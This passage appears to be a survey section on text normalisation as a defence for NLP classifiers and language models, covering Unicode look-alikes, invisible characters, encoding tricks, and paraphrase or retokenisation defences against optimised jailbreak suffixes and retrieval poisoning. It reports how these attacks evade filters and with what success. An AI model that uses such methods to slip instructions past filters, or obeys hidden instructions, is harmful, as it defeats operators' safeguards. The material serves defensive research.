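The last two attack figures are worst-case accuracies. Most sentences had so few possible encodings that the researchers could test them all, and they counted the rare exceptions as successes for the attacker. For the other three systems, they could search only a tiny fraction of the variants, so a better attack would probably lower their accuracies.

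The typo corrector is the more obvious normaliser, but it is a learned model that has to guess the intended word, and an attacker can look for errors that make it guess wrongly. Using the groups avoids this guesswork but lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points. On RTE, the hardest task, worst-case accuracy was 49.8%, no better than choosing at random between its two answers.

Grouping worked better when the attacker could only rearrange the letters inside each word. Worst-case accuracy was 81.4%, probably because few English words are rearrangements of each other, so the groups stay small. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend to synonyms, but thought inserted sentences and changes to sentence structure would be harder to handle.

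### Invisible and look-alike characters

An attacker can also change the character codes without changing what a reader sees. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied four ways to do this: invisible characters, look-alikes from other scripts, control characters that change the display order, and control characters that delete their neighbours. One such change could noticeably reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could make most models useless. The researchers attacked commercial services from Google and Microsoft as well as open models, including ones from Facebook and IBM. When they replaced a Latin "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike, Google Translate rendered it as the Russian word for "father".

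Much of the damage occurs in the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Unfamiliar characters can split common words into rare pieces and make the text much longer in tokens. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a detector of AI-written text received at most 512 tokens of each text. Only 5.2% of unaltered texts exceeded this limit, but 87.3% exceeded it after an attack with look-alike characters and 99.4% after one with invisible spaces.

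Phone networks do not remove these characters. In a test described in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact in text messages on Android phones and iPhones.

Boucher and colleagues proposed a normaliser that draws the text as an image and then reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), which reduces the text to what a person would see. In tests on a translation system, it stopped all the attacks that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alikes. But OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text, and the translation score on unaltered text fell by 6.2%. It takes less computation to handle each kind of change separately, by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alikes from a table and carrying out the reordering and deletion commands before the model receives the text.

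#### How much clean-up restores

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured how cleaning up the input text affects nine detectors of AI-written text. Each detector was set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. Invisible characters made one detector flag 98% of human documents, and removing them brought the figure back to 1%. Clean-up restored 97% of these documents byte for byte. After an attack with look-alike characters, it returned detection rates to 86% to 104% of normal, depending on the detector.

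The same clean-up did nothing against synonym replacement. After the attack replaced about a fifth of the words in each text, Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, identified 30% of the AI-written texts, down from 74%. A normaliser can detect a Cyrillic letter inside an English word because it is out of place, but a synonym is an ordinary word, and nothing in the text shows which word it replaced.

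In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), an attack using look-alike characters succeeded 41% of the time with or without NFKC. Adding a table of look-alikes to NFKC reduced the success rate to 2%.

A larger table of look-alike characters can do more harm than good. Shill and Nandi compared their own table of 47 look-alikes with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. The full list replaced more of the attacker's characters but also changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small table. Four of the nine detectors then wrongly flagged more human-written text as machine-generated. One reason is that the list, which is meant for comparing strings, turns some forms of capital I into a lower-case L.

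Clean-up may also work better if it is not applied to the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector whose developers first cleaned both the training texts and new inputs. They found that this removed the attacked examples the model could have learned from, so they switched to training on raw text and cleaning only new inputs. Wang and colleagues normalised both training texts and new inputs. With an exact normaliser, attacked training examples would become copies of the originals and add nothing, but they are useful when some attacks get through the clean-up.

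*Baszta* (2026) tested a broader normaliser in front of a Polish safety classifier. This normaliser also repairs spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. Six kinds of attack changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions without the normaliser and 3.0% with it. Look-alikes no longer had any effect. But the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and designed the normaliser to reverse them, so an attacker who designs attacks to get past it would probably succeed more often.

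### Characters that some languages need

A filter for English can delete invisible characters freely, but Persian spelling uses one of them. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from joining without putting a space between them, as in the standard spelling of "mi-ravam" ("I go"). According to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025), the character is very common, although informal writers often omit it or type a space instead. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) found it in 38% of survey responses written in Dari, the form of Persian spoken in Afghanistan. *The Right Byte First* (2026) reports that Sinhala, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia and Telugu texts also contain zero-width joiners or non-joiners.

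*DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category, including the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up scanned books in many languages, removes the zero-width space but keeps the joiner and non-joiner because they can carry meaning. Keeping them is better for Persian readers, but it leaves an attacker two invisible characters to use. A filter could reduce this risk by deleting them only between Latin letters, where ordinary spelling does not need them.

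Accents create a similar problem. The Polish normaliser does not restore accents that an attacker has removed, because that would require guessing the original word. Removing all accents instead would make some different words identical.

Normalisation can also help these languages. The Arabic and Persian versions of the letters kaf and yeh can look alike but have different codes. In the Afghan survey, 442 responses mentioned the closure of schools and universities, but a keyword search recorded none of them because the codes did not match. The same mismatch left six columns of the data at zero without producing an error message.

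### Language models and their input filters

Large language models can often understand misspelled text, but disguised characters still affect them. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reported average attack success rates of 58.7% for look-alike characters and 52% to 54% for invisible characters and characters that reorder text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five models from two companies would follow instructions hidden in invisible characters, and found that they were much more likely to do so when they had access to tools, since they could use these to decode the characters.

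Ordinary typing errors also reduce accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 90% to 70%, even when it reasoned step by step. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that surface changes to a prompt did the most harm and paraphrases did comparatively little. Under some of the changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models did. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

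Many services put a separate filter in front of the model. The filter may interpret text differently from the model, just as a NIDS may interpret traffic differently from the host behind it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends that the filter and the model handle Unicode the same way. It also recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised text and raising an alert if normalisation removed hidden characters, since their presence may itself be a warning sign.

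A language model can also decode text that its filter leaves encoded. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) caught look-alike and invisible characters and HTML codes, but missed instructions in Base64 or percent-encoding. The paper suggests decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result at every level. This is important because a language model, unlike a web server, has no fixed number of decoding steps for the filter to copy.

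Unicode clean-up does little against attacks that change more than characters. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes how to check this in advance by normalising a set of attack variants and counting how many distinct ones remain. NFKC, lower-casing and removing extra spaces merged none of the 100 variants stored for each test case. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested more aggressive filters, one of which also deletes repeated sentences and sentences that resemble known attacks. None reduced the success of two kinds of attack that flood the model with text.

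A system with a narrow purpose can use a true canonical form by accepting only a fixed list of commands. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this approach on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, replacing each instruction with the most similar approved command. This was the strongest of the pre-processing defences tested, but it can replace a valid instruction that is not on the list, and an attacker may still find wording that is matched to the wrong command. A general chatbot cannot use such a list because its users may ask for anything.

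### Paraphrasing and retokenising a prompt

For open-ended requests, a defender can have a second language model paraphrase the prompt before the main model reads it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The attack used an optimisation program to find a string of apparent gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, prevented a refusal. The researchers hoped that a paraphraser would keep the request and lose the gibberish. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser and measured how often three small models answered harmful requests:

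| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing almost completely cancelled the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped Alpaca only slightly, because Alpaca answers most harmful requests even without an attack, and a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. The slight improvement came from cases where the paraphraser itself refused.

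Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. The paraphraser sometimes answered a request instead of rewording it, and the main model then thanked the user for the information.

A paraphraser is therefore only an approximate normaliser. It may change the meaning of a request, and it may reword two equivalent requests differently. Jain and colleagues also made its output partly random, so the same prompt could be paraphrased differently each time. Because the paraphraser is a learned model, an attacker can target it as well. The researchers demonstrated this with a different paraphraser, Llama 2, whose parameters they had. They used the same optimisation program to find an input that Llama 2 "paraphrased" into exactly the ten-token attack string they had chosen. They expected this to be much harder if the attacker had no access to the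 paraphraser.

They also tested retokenisation, which keeps the wording but splits the text into smaller tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". The split is random, so retokenisation produces many forms instead of one. The defence relies on the attack string needing a particular sequence of tokens. At the best setting, the attack's success fell from 79% to 52% for Vicuna and from 95% to 52% for Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% for a third model, Falcon. The rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests that contained no attack also rose, from 6% to 11%, possibly because it had learned to refuse such requests only in their usual tokens.

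#### Tests with attackers who adapt

In 2023, Jain and colleagues thought simple defences might work better for language models than they had for images, because searching for attack strings was slow and took a lot of computation. They warned that better search methods could change this.

Later tests support the warning. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences for language models and got past most of them over 90% of the time. They noted that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences was a paraphraser, so the results are only indirect evidence about paraphrasing.

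*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) provides a more direct test, on systems that search documents or emails before answering. The attacker plants a text designed to match users' questions, and the defender paraphrases each question before the search. In most tests, paraphrasing reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10%, and the effect disappeared once the attacker prepared for several paraphrases at once. This defence leaves the attacker's text unchanged, so the result may not carry over to defences that rewrite it.

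*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence. The attacker rewords the abstract of a scientific paper to get a better score from a language model that reviews the paper. Rewording the abstract again before the review removed only part of the advantage, even though the attacker had not planned for this defence.

Paraphrasing can also destroy the evidence a classifier needs. Shill and Nandi made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 AI-written texts and had a detector score the paraphrases instead of the originals. The detector's AUC fell from 95% to 81%, and from 96% to 77% when an attacker had already paraphrased the AI-written texts. The detector works by recognising an AI system's style, and paraphrasing had put all the texts in the paraphraser's style.
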